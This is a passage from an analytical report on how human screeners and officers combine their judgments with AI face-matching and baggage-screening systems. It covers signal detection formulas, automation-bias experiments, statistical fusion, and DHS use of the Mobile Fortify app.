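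Suppose a screener with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.5 and software with a d′ of 2.5 examine the same bags. If half the bags contain a threat and neither leans towards one answer, the screener will be right about 77% of them and the software about 89%. (Each figure is the share of a bell curve that lies below d′/2.)

Now let both rate how suspicious each bag looks, on scales with the same amount of random error. The best way to combine the ratings is to weight each by its owner's d′ and add them up. In the weighted sum, the average threat lies 1.5² + 2.5² = 8.5 points above the average harmless bag. If the two make independent errors, some of these cancel out, and the random spread of the sum is only √8.5, or 2.92. Dividing the gap by the spread gives the sensitivity of the pair:

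d′ (combined) = √(1.5² + 2.5²) = 2.92

That is 93% correct. The weaker partner has removed nearly a third of the software's errors.

Independence is a strong assumption, however. A harmless bag that happens to look bad to the software may also look bad to the screener, and then adding the ratings cancels less of the error. If a and b are the two sensitivities and ρ is the correlation between the errors, the best possible result is

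d′ (combined) = √[(a² + b² − 2ρab) / (1 − ρ²)]

With ρ at zero this is the earlier formula. For the screener and the software it gives:

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Best combined d′ | Correct | Gain over the software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.92 | 92.8% | 3.3 points |
| 0.2 | 2.70 | 91.1% | 1.7 points |
| 0.4 | 2.56 | 90.0% | 0.5 points |
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 89.6% | 0.2 points |
| 0.6 | 2.50 | 89.4% | none |

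The gain reaches zero at 0.6 because 1.5 divided by 2.5 is 0.6. When the correlation equals the ratio of the weaker d′ to the stronger, the screener's rating is in effect a noisier copy of the software's, and adds nothing for someone who already has the original. (Above that point the formula rises again, but only because the best rule would then treat the screener's suspicion as a reason to clear the bag. No checkpoint is going to work that way.)

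*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) derived an equivalent formula and estimated the correlations from 4,800 images. People and neural networks named the objects in these images, which were blurred by visual noise. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. Other things being equal, a machine is therefore a better partner for a person than a second person is. But if the correlation were also 0.4 for baggage, the screener in the example could add only half a percentage point, while a screener as good as the software could raise the pair to 93%.

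The better the software is, the harder it is for a screener to improve on its results. If the software's d′ rises to 3.75 (97% correct) while the screener's stays at 1.5, the ratio of the screener's d′ to the software's falls to 0.4, and a correlation of 0.4 is then enough to eliminate the gain from combining them.

### Why people and machines fail on the same cases

Much of the difficulty comes from the images. Poor lighting, a turned head or a ten-year gap between two photographs removes information that any observer would need. Two strangers who look very alike to an officer may also look very alike to software. In most experiments the person and the software are given the same pictures, so neither can supply the missing information.

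*Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) measured this overlap on 168 pairs of faces by comparing a face-recognition network's similarity scores with the accuracy of 383 people who had judged the pairs without help. When both photographs showed the same person, people were more accurate on pairs with higher similarity scores, with a correlation of 0.56. When the photographs showed different people, people were less accurate on pairs with higher scores, but the correlation was weaker, at −0.27.

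Neither number can be used as ρ in the formula, because averaging over many people cancels out each person's random errors. The overlap is probably smaller for a single officer. There were also many exceptions. Some pairs that more than 90% of people got right were close to the network's cut-off, and some that fewer than half of people got right were easy for the network. A team could gain from such cases if the person knew which ones they were.

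### Five face-matching experiments

Carragher and Hancock then tested whether seeing a machine's answers helped people make better decisions. The final samples of their five experiments totalled 608 adults in the UK, recruited through an online platform. Each participant first judged alone whether each of 84 pairs of faces showed the same person, and half did. For another 84 pairs, some participants saw "Computer says:" followed by "same" or "different", while a control group was told that the computer was offline. The researchers told everyone to correct the computer when they thought it was wrong, and in all but one experiment they also gave its exact accuracy.

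The real network got every pair right, so the experimenters created errors by reversing some of its answers. In most experiments they chose the pairs closest to the network's cut-off, where a real system would be most likely to fail. The last column of the table is the midpoint between the machine's accuracy and the participants' accuracy without help.

| Machine's answers | Machine alone | People before | People aided | Midpoint |
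|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% | 86.5% |
| Accurate, with a similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% | 86.9% |
| Slightly less accurate | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% | 84.8% |
| The same, accuracy not disclosed | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% | 83.6% |
| Close to guessing | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% | 64.4% |
| The same, accuracy not disclosed | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% | 65.4% |
| Errors on pairs easy for people | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% | 82.9% |
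| Errors on pairs hard for people | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% | 83.5% |

People improved by seven to ten percentage points with every accurate machine, while the control groups hardly changed. In the first experiment, the aided participants' d′ rose from 1.67 to 2.34, but the machine's was 3.96. A participant could have matched the machine by copying all its answers without looking at the faces. With each accurate machine, aided participants did significantly worse overall than the machine alone.

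The machine whose accuracy was close to chance did no measurable harm. Participants largely disregarded it, even when the instructions said only that it would be correct on "most" trials. They could apparently tell a very bad machine from a good one, but it is much harder to tell which of a good machine's answers are wrong.

The fifth experiment gave people their best chance to beat the machine, one version of which erred only on pairs that between 89% and 99% of people had got right without help. Carragher and Hancock predicted that participants would catch these errors, follow the machine on everything else and so outperform it. But the participants' d′ was only 2.27, compared with the machine's 2.62.

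Later experiments also found that people with an AI aid did worse than the AI alone. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024), the system made no errors, and no participant matched it. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), the system was correct 92.3% of the time, and participants' average accuracy with its help was lower.

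### Bags, birds and hotel reviews

Faces are an unusual stimulus, so the same result may not apply to baggage. Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2022), in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, asked participants to look for a knife in coloured X-ray images, with and without an aid that was right 93% of the time. Over three experiments they varied when the aid's answer appeared, how sure participants could be of what the target looked like, and how common knives were. They compared the results with several statistical models of teamwork, from ideal to very inefficient. The least efficient model, in which the person defers to the aid with a probability of 50%, fit the results best.

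Someone who tossed a coin to decide whether to copy the machine would on average score at the midpoint in the table above, and the aided face-matchers scored close to it or slightly below. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024), a formal reanalysis of their data, also found that the least efficient models came closest to their performance. The face-matchers weren't literally tossing coins, because with the machine that was close to guessing they stayed near 75%, while a coin toss would have lowered their accuracy to about 65%. The coin-toss model describes how much of a good machine's advantage people waste, but it doesn't explain why.

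People's inefficient use of aids doesn't seem to come from a general inability to work with a partner. In an abstract signal-detection task described in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020), people working with an aid that had a sensitivity (d′) of 3 used the available information much less efficiently than pairs of people did, even though the aid also indicated its level of certainty.

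The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, combinations outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). That shortfall was 0.27 in tasks that required a choice between fixed options, which include nearly everything a screener or border officer does with an alarm or a match.

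Results varied enormously between experiments, and much depended on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
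|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Some researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. For homeland security, this is discouraging for face matching, where software now outperforms most people, but more encouraging for tasks where staff still have greater expertise.

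The experiments in the meta-analysis used AI from 2023 or earlier. Newer systems are more accurate, so a person with an AI aid is now probably more likely to do worse than the AI alone on tasks of this kind. But the experiments may also have put participants at a disadvantage. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found only 10 in which participants were ever told the right answer. The typical participant worked through 30 cases in one session, with no practice or feedback.

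In Berger and colleagues' analysis, combinations with feedback performed 0.12 above the better partner, and those without it performed 0.17 below. Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and the evidence that they differed from each other was tentative. None of the 74 papers varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those ten may explain the difference. The possible effect of feedback still matters for screeners, who seldom learn about a threat they missed.

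### How teams lose accuracy

An operator who reviews a machine's answers can err by accepting wrong answers or by overturning correct ones. Automation bias is one cause of the first error, which gets most of the attention. But when the machine is accurate, the second error can easily reduce accuracy more, because the machine gives many more correct answers than wrong ones.

In the first face-matching experiment, most of the errors made by aided participants came from overturning the machine's correct answers. The machine made two errors in 84 pairs, while the average aided participant made about 14, so at least 12 of those 14 were correct answers that the participant overturned. Participants also accepted some of the machine's errors. On the few pairs with a wrong label, they were less accurate than people who saw the same pairs without a label, by about 5 percentage points when the faces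 belonged to the same person and about 15 when they did not.

More generally, suppose the machine is wrong in a share e of cases. Reviewing helps only if

e × (share of wrong answers corrected) > (1 − e) × (share of correct answers overturned)

A machine that is right 97.6% of the time gives about 41 correct answers for every wrong one. A reviewer who catches half of its errors still does more harm than good if they overturn more than about 1.2% of its correct answers, and few people match unfamiliar faces reliably enough to stay below that rate.

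Even an ideal operator can leave most of the software's errors in place. Suppose the screener with a d′ of 1.5 uses software with a d′ of 2.5 that shows only "threat" or "no threat". If their errors are independent, the ideal screener overrules the software only when the image strongly contradicts it. The screener then overturns about 1.5% of the software's correct answers and 25% of its wrong ones, for a final accuracy of about 91%. A supervisor who reproached the screener for every error left in place would be encouraging more overruling, which would make decisions worse overall.

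### Averaging independent judgements

The screener's hardest task is deciding, for each bag, whether to rely on their own judgment or the machine's rating. Statistical fusion removes that task because the person and the machine rate each bag separately, and a formula combines the two ratings.

In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) tested 184 people and four algorithms, developed between 2015 and 2017, on 20 difficult pairs of faces. They measured accuracy as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair receives a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. The median forensic examiner, a professional who compares faces for use in court, scored 0.93, and the best algorithm scored 0.96. When they put that algorithm's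 scores on the same scale as an examiner's ratings and averaged the two, the median rose to 1.0, which was better than averaging two examiners. Averaging in the weakest algorithm, which scored 0.68, did not improve on the examiners' accuracy.

Such teams can still err even when their median score on 20 pairs is perfect. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, with 84 pairs from the same collection that Carragher and Hancock used. The 73 judges ranged from students to examiners, and the machine alone scored 0.947. Averaging each person's judgments with the machine's produced a mean score of 0.962, but about a quarter of the teams did worse than the machine, and the lowest scored 0.874.

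Averaging helped when the two partners were about equally accurate and hurt when one was much more accurate than the other. A person could score up to 0.092 below the machine and still improve its result. Using the average only for people within that distance, and the machine's answer alone for everyone else, raised the mean to 0.969, with no result below the machine's own. The experimenters chose this cut-off because it worked best on these data, so another group of people would probably gain a little less. On the 20-pair test from 2018, the best cut-off was 0.188, about twice as large. Averaging everyone with the machine on that test gave a mean of 0.944, below the machine's 0.958.

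A weak partner can make a plain average less accurate than the stronger partner alone, because the average weights both equally. In the baggage example, averaging the software with a screener of d′ 1.5 gives 2.83, close to the ideal 2.92. With a screener of d′ 0.5 it gives 2.12, well below the software's own 2.5. Weighting each judgment by skill would avoid this, but it requires knowing how good each person is. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2025) describes a more flexible method that uses confidence in each case and learns from past cases how far human and machine errors overlap.

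Fusion did better than advice in these experiments, though the comparison isn't entirely fair. The 2025 analysis used an older and weaker network than the one behind Carragher and Hancock's machine, so people had more room to contribute. The difference still fits the theory, because a rating given before the person sees the machine's answer keeps its independent information, and combining the ratings by formula avoids human impatience and overconfidence.

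An agency that adopted fusion would need every officer to rate every case before seeing the output, which takes time. Officers would also no longer be supervising the system, because their ratings would count as evidence in an average but they would have no power to reject the result. Carragher and Hancock, who suggest fusion as a remedy, add that operators would still need a way to flag egregious errors by the machine.

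### Do results from novices apply to professionals?

Carragher and Hancock's participants earned £2.50 for about 18 minutes of work, and their mistakes had no consequences for anyone. A border officer compares faces for a living and may know the system's weaknesses, so it's reasonable to doubt that we can learn much about officers from these participants.

Studies of passport staff weaken the objection considerably. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) asked people to pick out the right person from lists of candidates that commercial software had found in a database of passport photographs, or to say that nobody on the list matched. Passport officers who checked an average of 60 such lists a day did no better than untrained students, and both groups were wrong more than half the time. In an earlier study cited by Carragher and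 Hancock, passport officers were on average no more accurate than untrained people at matching pairs of faces, but individual officers' accuracy ranged from 57% to 95%. However, Mueller and colleagues cite German passport officers who did outperform novices.

Forensic examiners, by contrast, outperformed students in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023), which also tested seven "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional natural gift for faces. On a test modelled on the passport officers' candidate lists, examiners scored 69%, super-recognisers 76% and students 46%. The 2018 comparison found a similar gap, with a median AUC of 0.93 for examiners and 0.68 for students, although some examiners scored below the median student.

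Job experience is therefore a weak indicator of ability, and specialist training and selection are somewhat better ones. This matters for supervision because an operator has to know when to overrule the AI. Ordinary people have only moderate insight into how good they are at matching faces. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found that both specialist groups had some insight into their own accuracy.

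None of these studies shows how trained examiners act when they can already see a machine's answer. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) found that novices who were highly accurate with the aid tended to be already good at matching faces. They speculated that exceptional professionals might suit the oversight role better. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covered doctors, students and crowdworkers, the type of participant made no significant difference.

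The examiners' results are also harder to apply at a border because officers there have less time. The examiners in the 2018 comparison had three months to finish 20 pairs and could use their professional tools. They also did well on shorter tests that allowed up to 30 seconds per pair, but that is still a long time for an officer with a queue to spend on one comparison.

### When a person should stay in the decision anyway

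Many studies count it as a success when an accurate AI improves on the performance of unaided people. In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar (2024) ask why, legal and ethical reasons aside, a person should be involved at all if following the AI always gives the best result.

The best accuracy argument for including a person is that they may have information the machine lacks. The face-matching experiments ruled this out by giving both the same two photographs, but an officer at a passport desk can also feel that a page is too thick or notice that the traveller cannot read the language of the supposed home country. Such evidence, like the date of birth in the earlier street-arrest example, is largely independent of the face match, so even a modest contribution could help.

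An agency could measure whether combining an officer's judgement with the machine's output helps. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose making two predictions of the truth from past cases, one using only the machine's outputs and the other also using the human judgements. Each prediction leads to a decision with a payoff that reflects how serious each kind of error is. The difference in average payoff is the most that the human judgements could add if someone used them perfectly. If it is close to zero, better teamwork will not help, and the officer needs either better information or other work. The calculation requires records of what officers thought before they saw the output and reliable knowledge of who was an impostor, which may be harder to obtain.

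People may also be worth keeping where the machine's average accuracy doesn't apply. Passport gates send travellers to an officer when they find a mismatch or cannot process a face. In the second case, the officer has no machine answer to make worse. A broken camera or a group of travellers unlike those in the test data can also make a published accuracy figure useless, and a person may notice. Participants in the fifth face-matching experiment failed to correct some errors that should have been obvious, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on people noticing. But those errors were scattered among mostly correct answers, and people were much better at recognising when a machine was hardly working at all.

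Finally, the law may require a person to decide, and someone has to answer for an arrest or a refusal of entry. Those can be sufficient reasons to have a person decide even where that lowers accuracy. An agency should then find out how much accuracy it is losing, and whether it could lose less by having the officer judge before seeing the AI's output. In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, letting people decide added about 12 errors in every 84 pairs.

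## Why do operators accept wrong outputs?

A wrong answer from a machine can make people less accurate than no answer would. Carragher and Hancock's participants, for example, were less accurate on mislabelled pairs of faces than people who saw the same pairs without a label.

Automation bias can lead operators to act on a wrong output (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). Several mechanisms can produce this bias. The output can change how much evidence an operator demands. Operators may turn their attention elsewhere after a long record of correct outputs. Disagreeing with the machine can be harder than agreeing, and sometimes the other evidence is so poor that operators have only the output to rely on. The remedy depends on the mechanism, so a reminder to stay alert won't help an officer who is already looking hard at a bad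 photograph.

### A label changes how much resemblance people demand

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a paper test with 12 difficult pairs of faces. The volunteers rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain that the faces belonged to different people to absolutely certain that they belonged to the same person. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a coloured label, "same person" or "different people", which some were told came from a computer and the rest were told came from a human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw "same person" and half saw "different people", so any difference between the two halves' answers came from the label.

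When a pair showed two different people, volunteers accepted it as a match 25% of the time under a "same" label and 17% of the time under a "different" label. For real matches, the figures were 72% and 66%. Volunteers could tell faces apart about equally well under either label, with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.24 under "same" and 1.38 under "different", a difference within the margin of error. But they needed less resemblance to answer "same" when the pair was already labelled that way, and the criterion was 0.05 under "same" and 0.27 under "different". Near the middle of the scale, the label shifted responses by a full step, such as from "not sure" to "somewhat certain this is the same person".

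The label moved volunteers' answers by nearly the same amount whether it supposedly came from a person or a computer, even though more volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify a face (18%) than a computer's (8%). This suggests that the effect doesn't depend on special respect for computers. A second officer who sees the first one's answer is probably open to the same influence, which supports the EU's requirement of separate verification.

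Overall accuracy hardly changed because the labels were right only half the time, and their good and bad effects cancelled out. A real system is right far more often, so its labels would improve average accuracy while still making its errors harder to catch.

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, tested whether people can ignore the label. They ran three experiments, each with 30 students at the University of Kent. The students judged 210 pairs of faces, of which 15 showed different people. In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were correct, 20% were wrong and 20% read "unresolved", as a passport gate might report when its comparison is inconclusive.

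The first group was told to ignore the labels. Its accuracy still fell from 81% with correct labels to 72% with wrong ones on same-person pairs, and from 69% to 61% on pairs of different people. The second group was told that some labels were wrong and to check each pair carefully, which is close to what an agency would tell its officers. With wrong labels, its accuracy fell from 85% to 66% on same-person pairs and from 70% to 48% on pairs of different people. Asking people to verify the labels seems to have made the labels more influential, perhaps because people have to take an answer seriously to check it.

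Fysh and Bindemann suspected that the labels drew attention away from the faces. Howard and colleagues' results count against that explanation, since less attention to the faces should have lowered d′. But the volunteers in that study had unlimited time and no other work, and attention is much more likely to lapse on a long shift.

### After a long run of correct answers

Complacency means checking a machine less because it has been right for a long time. Attention is limited, and an operator who has never caught an error has little reason to devote much of it to looking for one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review of earlier experiments in which Lyell and Coiera reported that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving the software can therefore make its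 remaining errors harder for the operator to catch.

Fysh and Bindemann tried to produce complacency in their third experiment. Wrong labels appeared only in the last of three blocks, and in the first block the students learned after each answer whether they had been right. In the last block, accuracy was 25 points lower with a wrong label than with a correct one on same-person pairs, and 39 points lower on pairs of different people.

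The 39-point figure is uncertain because each student saw just one mislabelled pair of different people in that block, so it depends on only 30 answers. Accuracy with wrong labels was clearly worse than in the first experiment, but not clearly worse than in the second. Something other than the labels may also have caused some of the decline. When the label read "unresolved", students in the third experiment caught as few as 40% of the pairs of different people, compared with 63% and 69% in the earlier experiments. They may have learned from the feedback that nearly all the pairs showed the same person.

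Border officers learn the same lesson at work. Fysh and Bindemann cite older projections by Frontex, the EU's border agency, that passport gates would accept impostors on 0.1% of trials and reject genuine travellers on 5 to 10%. At those rates, nearly every error an officer notices is the rejection of a genuine traveller. Officers therefore get a lot of practice overruling "different" decisions but almost none overruling "same" decisions, even though a wrong "same" lets an impostor through.

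### What it costs to disagree

Operators can often accept an output with one tap, but rejecting it can require another search, a written reason and a conversation with a supervisor while the queue grows. Kahn and colleagues quote a common description of automation bias as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking", meaning a shortcut that saves effort. This shortcut usually works because the machine's output is usually right.

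Fear of blame can also lead officers to accept a wrong match. According to research summarised by Kahn and colleagues, people blame others less for harm caused by failing to act than for the same harm caused by acting. This would seem to make officers reluctant to arrest anyone, unless procedures make releasing the person feel like the action. If everyone expects an officer to follow a match, letting the person go is the step that needs explaining. An officer who overrules a correct match has a personal mistake on record, whereas one who follows a wrong match can point to the software. Elish's crumple-zone argument suggests that the officer who followed the wrong match may still get the blame, but only if the error comes to light.

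This mechanism is plausible, but the face-matching experiments can't show how strong it is because no participant faced a supervisor, an angry traveller or an inquiry. When standing procedures tell staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues attribute the resulting errors to the organisation rather than the operator, and retraining operators would not correct them.

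### When there is little else to go on

Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, repeated the Maryland test with one change. For some participants, they covered the lower half of one face in each pair with a digital mask. The labels were again random, though participants believed an algorithm had produced them. The table gives the share of different-person pairs that people wrongly accepted under each label, and the distance between the two criteria. Its first row is the original experiment, which pooled labels from computer and human sources.

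| Condition | Wrongly accepted, label "same" | Wrongly accepted, label "different" | Criterion shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard and colleagues, no masks | 25% | 17% | 0.22 |
| Barragan and colleagues, no masks | 21% | 16% | 0.21 |
| Masks | 33% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Masks, "95% accurate" algorithm | 32% | 21% | 0.25 |
| Masks, "65% accurate" algorithm | 29% | 24% | 0.16 |

The label had more than twice the effect on the criterion with masks as without them. Accuracy fell from about 80% to between 63% and 70%, but people rated themselves just as certain. They apparently didn't notice that they were relying less on the faces and more on the label, so a supervisor will learn little by asking officers how sure they were.

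The last two rows come from a second study of 497 people, most of whom first read how accurate the algorithm supposedly was. The label then had less influence, although only the 65% result differs clearly from the 0.45 for masks without accuracy information. People's accuracy did not improve. They can know that a machine makes errors without knowing which of its answers are wrong.

Barragan and colleagues acknowledge that a modern commercial algorithm would have judged all of these face pairs correctly. The errors such software does make are likely to be harder for people to catch. A wrong match usually involves two people who look very alike, so the officer has to find a difference that the software missed. A wrong rejection often has a visible cause, such as a mask, an injury or a blurred image. Human review may therefore work fairly well for rejections but poorly for false matches, and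 an average over both would hide the difference.

### Does experience with AI protect people?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of each whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. After answering, most received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

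People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for those with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People were also about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after AI advice in the harder rounds, which fits the results for masked faces.

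The curve is weaker evidence about automation bias than the paper's title suggests. The advice was right or wrong at random, so some people who switched were correcting a mistake. There are also few people at the top of the scale, since only 25 of the 9,000 got both factual questions about AI right. And the survey dates from 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Army's academy, West Point, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They counted an answer as automation bias only if the person switched to wrong AI advice in a trial where the visible parts of the aircraft were enough to identify it. This happened in 3.9% of the cadets' trials and 9.0% of the public's. Among only the trials where the advice was wrong, they estimated rates of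 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and background in AI.

Cadets also switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when it was described as still being tested (4.6%). Members of the public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%).

Kahn and colleagues call this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The result is encouraging, but cadets are not serving officers, and the task involved no real danger. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer. The difference between the groups remained after statistical adjustment for skill, but the two surveys were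 three years apart, and the cadets differed from the public in many ways besides their training. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused the difference, and they recommend testing officers in the middle and later stages of their careers.

### Mobile Fortify on the street

Mobile Fortify, the phone app that ICE and CBP officers have used since May 2025, combines most of these mechanisms. An officer points the phone's camera at a person, and the app sends the picture to CBP, whose systems compare the face with stored images. If there is no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints for a second search, according to Biometric Update. The app then displays possible matches with biographical details, including whether the person has a removal order. CBP runs the matching software, so ICE's supervisors depend on CBP to know how it behaves.

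Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported from federal records that the databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images. Barragan and colleagues note that testers often set face-recognition software to allow one false match in a million comparisons. At that setting, a search for a stranger among 250 million images would produce about 250 false matches. A system on this scale therefore needs a much stricter cut-off, or has to show only the top candidates. Either way, the size of the database makes the officer's job harder, because any wrong candidate the officer sees will be among the closest lookalikes in a very large collection.

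Officials said that officers had used the facial recognition app more than 100,000 times, according to The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology*. The article also describes an operation in Lake Worth, Florida, where ICE officers scanned two Guatemalan men whom a state trooper had stopped. The app indicated that one had received a notice to appear in court. An officer told a reporter that anyone with an earlier arrest and a photograph in the databases would produce a hit. This is a fair description of correct matches, but it omits the possibility that the app could match someone to another person's record.

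*ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) refers to earlier reporting by 404 Media that the app had misidentified one woman twice. Scanning a face again can expose an error if the second search returns a different name. If the same name comes back, the officer has learned very little, because the same software has compared the same face with the same records. Dividing the known errors by 100,000 would not give an error rate, because a wrong match comes to light only when somebody establishes who the person is.

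Officers have also scanned American citizens. A correct match could well free a citizen whom officers had stopped without papers, and officials told reporters that the app had led to fewer detentions of people with legal status, though The Independent gave no figures. A citizen who produces no match gains nothing from the scan, and an officer would be wrong to treat the lack of a record as evidence of unlawful presence.

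How much weight officers give to a match is in dispute. A coalition letter published by the privacy group EPIC (2025) objected that ICE was using the app as a "definitive determination of immigration status", contrary to the sole-basis rule. But in 2026, according to La Nación's *El nuevo método del ICE para identificar migrantes*, DHS described the results as advisory and said that officers must confirm them through established procedures and additional information. DHS also said the results were neither the sole nor the principal basis for enforcement.

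DHS nevertheless classifies the app as high-impact. If the results really are not a principal basis for enforcement, DHS could have argued for an exemption, as it did for dozens of other tools, though it may have classified the app this way out of caution.

The AI inventory is better evidence than either side's description, though it covers safeguards, not what officers do. In January 2026, the app lacked several required safeguards, as described earlier, and its independent evaluation was unfinished. MeriTalk reported that DHS was also still working to establish "sufficient and periodic training for operators". Officers were already making arrests with the app by then. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats had criticised the department for deploying it while it was still in beta testing. In Barragan and colleagues' experiments, people who had no information about a machine's accuracy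 gave its answers the most weight.

FedScoop reported that by July DHS had generally filled in the risk sections for its high-impact tools, but the article did not discuss Mobile Fortify. Even a completed entry would not show how often officers reject a match.

The courts may not answer that question either. Illinois and Chicago sued DHS, CBP and ICE on January 12, 2026, over the deployment of Border Patrol agents in the state. They alleged violations of the Tenth Amendment and of the law on agency procedure, and asked for an injunction, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*. Biometric Update reports that the complaint cites department documents allowing agents to use the facial recognition app whenever they "encounter an individual or associates of that individual". The complaint also alleges that DHS dropped protections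 that had applied at ports of entry, including limits on keeping data and a way for citizens to opt out. A judge could rule on the deployment without considering how carefully agents compare faces.

### An instruction without a photograph

ICE has also planned to give face search to local police who enforce immigration law under its direction. CBP released an app for these officers, Mobile Identify, in November 2025, but it was available only until December, according to the House Democrats. In June 2026, Cox described an internal document outlining a planned app that could reach more than a thousand agencies. Two weeks later, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reported that some forces already had access.

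The planned app would give the operator less to check. According to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*, it would search more than 250 million records and text the officer either an instruction not to detain the person under ICE's authority or a reference code for getting more information from ICE. Biometric Update believed this app was Mobile Fortify, whereas Cox described it as a second app.

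A reply like that gives the local officer no stored photograph to compare with the person in front of them. This removes one weak check, but it could add a better one if someone at ICE examines the match before answering the officer who quotes the code. If that person only reads out the record, two people will have handled the match without either of them checking it.

### When is it a mistake to follow the machine?

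Operators who accept wrong outputs are not necessarily biased. An accurate machine is usually right, so a sensible person should follow it most of the time, and will then also follow it when it is wrong. As the earlier baggage example showed, even an ideal screener leaves most of a good machine's errors uncorrected.

Signal detection theory makes it possible to say how far a label *should* move someone. Suppose that half of all pairs show the same person and that the machine's errors are independent of the judge's. To be right as often as possible, the judge should set the criterion lower after a "same" label than after a "different" label by

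ideal shift = 2 × ln[p / (1 − p)] / d′

where p is the machine's accuracy and ln is the natural logarithm. Participants in Barragan and colleagues' second study had a d′ of about 1 with masked faces. For a machine that is right 65% of the time, the ideal shift is then about 1.2. For one that is right 95% of the time it is 5.9, which means following the machine almost without exception. The participants' actual shifts were 0.16 and 0.25.

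The participants relied on the labels far too little, given what the researchers had told them. But the labels were random (p = 0.5), so the ideal shift was zero and any influence was too much. The participants got no feedback that could have revealed this. Whether they overrelied or underrelied therefore depends on whether one judges them by the machine's true accuracy or by what they could have known about it.

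Overreliance is still a meaningful concept, but this limits what can prove it. Kahn and colleagues sensibly counted acceptance of wrong advice only where the picture itself contained the answer. The equivalent test for a street stop is what other information the officer had or could easily have obtained. An officer who arrests the wrong person after a match with a near-double may have broken the sole-basis rule, but has not necessarily trusted the software more than it deserved. The case for overreliance is much stronger if the officer disregarded a valid document the person was holding, or never asked for a date of birth.

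An inquiry would therefore need to know what was on the screen, what the person said and showed to the officer, and whether the officer looked at what the person showed before or after the scan. It would also need to know how accurate the app is on photographs taken in the street, since test results from well-lit portraits could make the officer's trust in the app look more reasonable than it was. If the officer's instructions were to treat a match as definitive, the inquiry should start with whoever wrote those instructions.

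## Why do operators dismiss correct alarms?

Screeners can clear a bag that the machine has correctly flagged as containing a threat. Mueller and colleagues call this underuse of a reliable aid "disuse." At a checkpoint, much of it happens because threats are rare.

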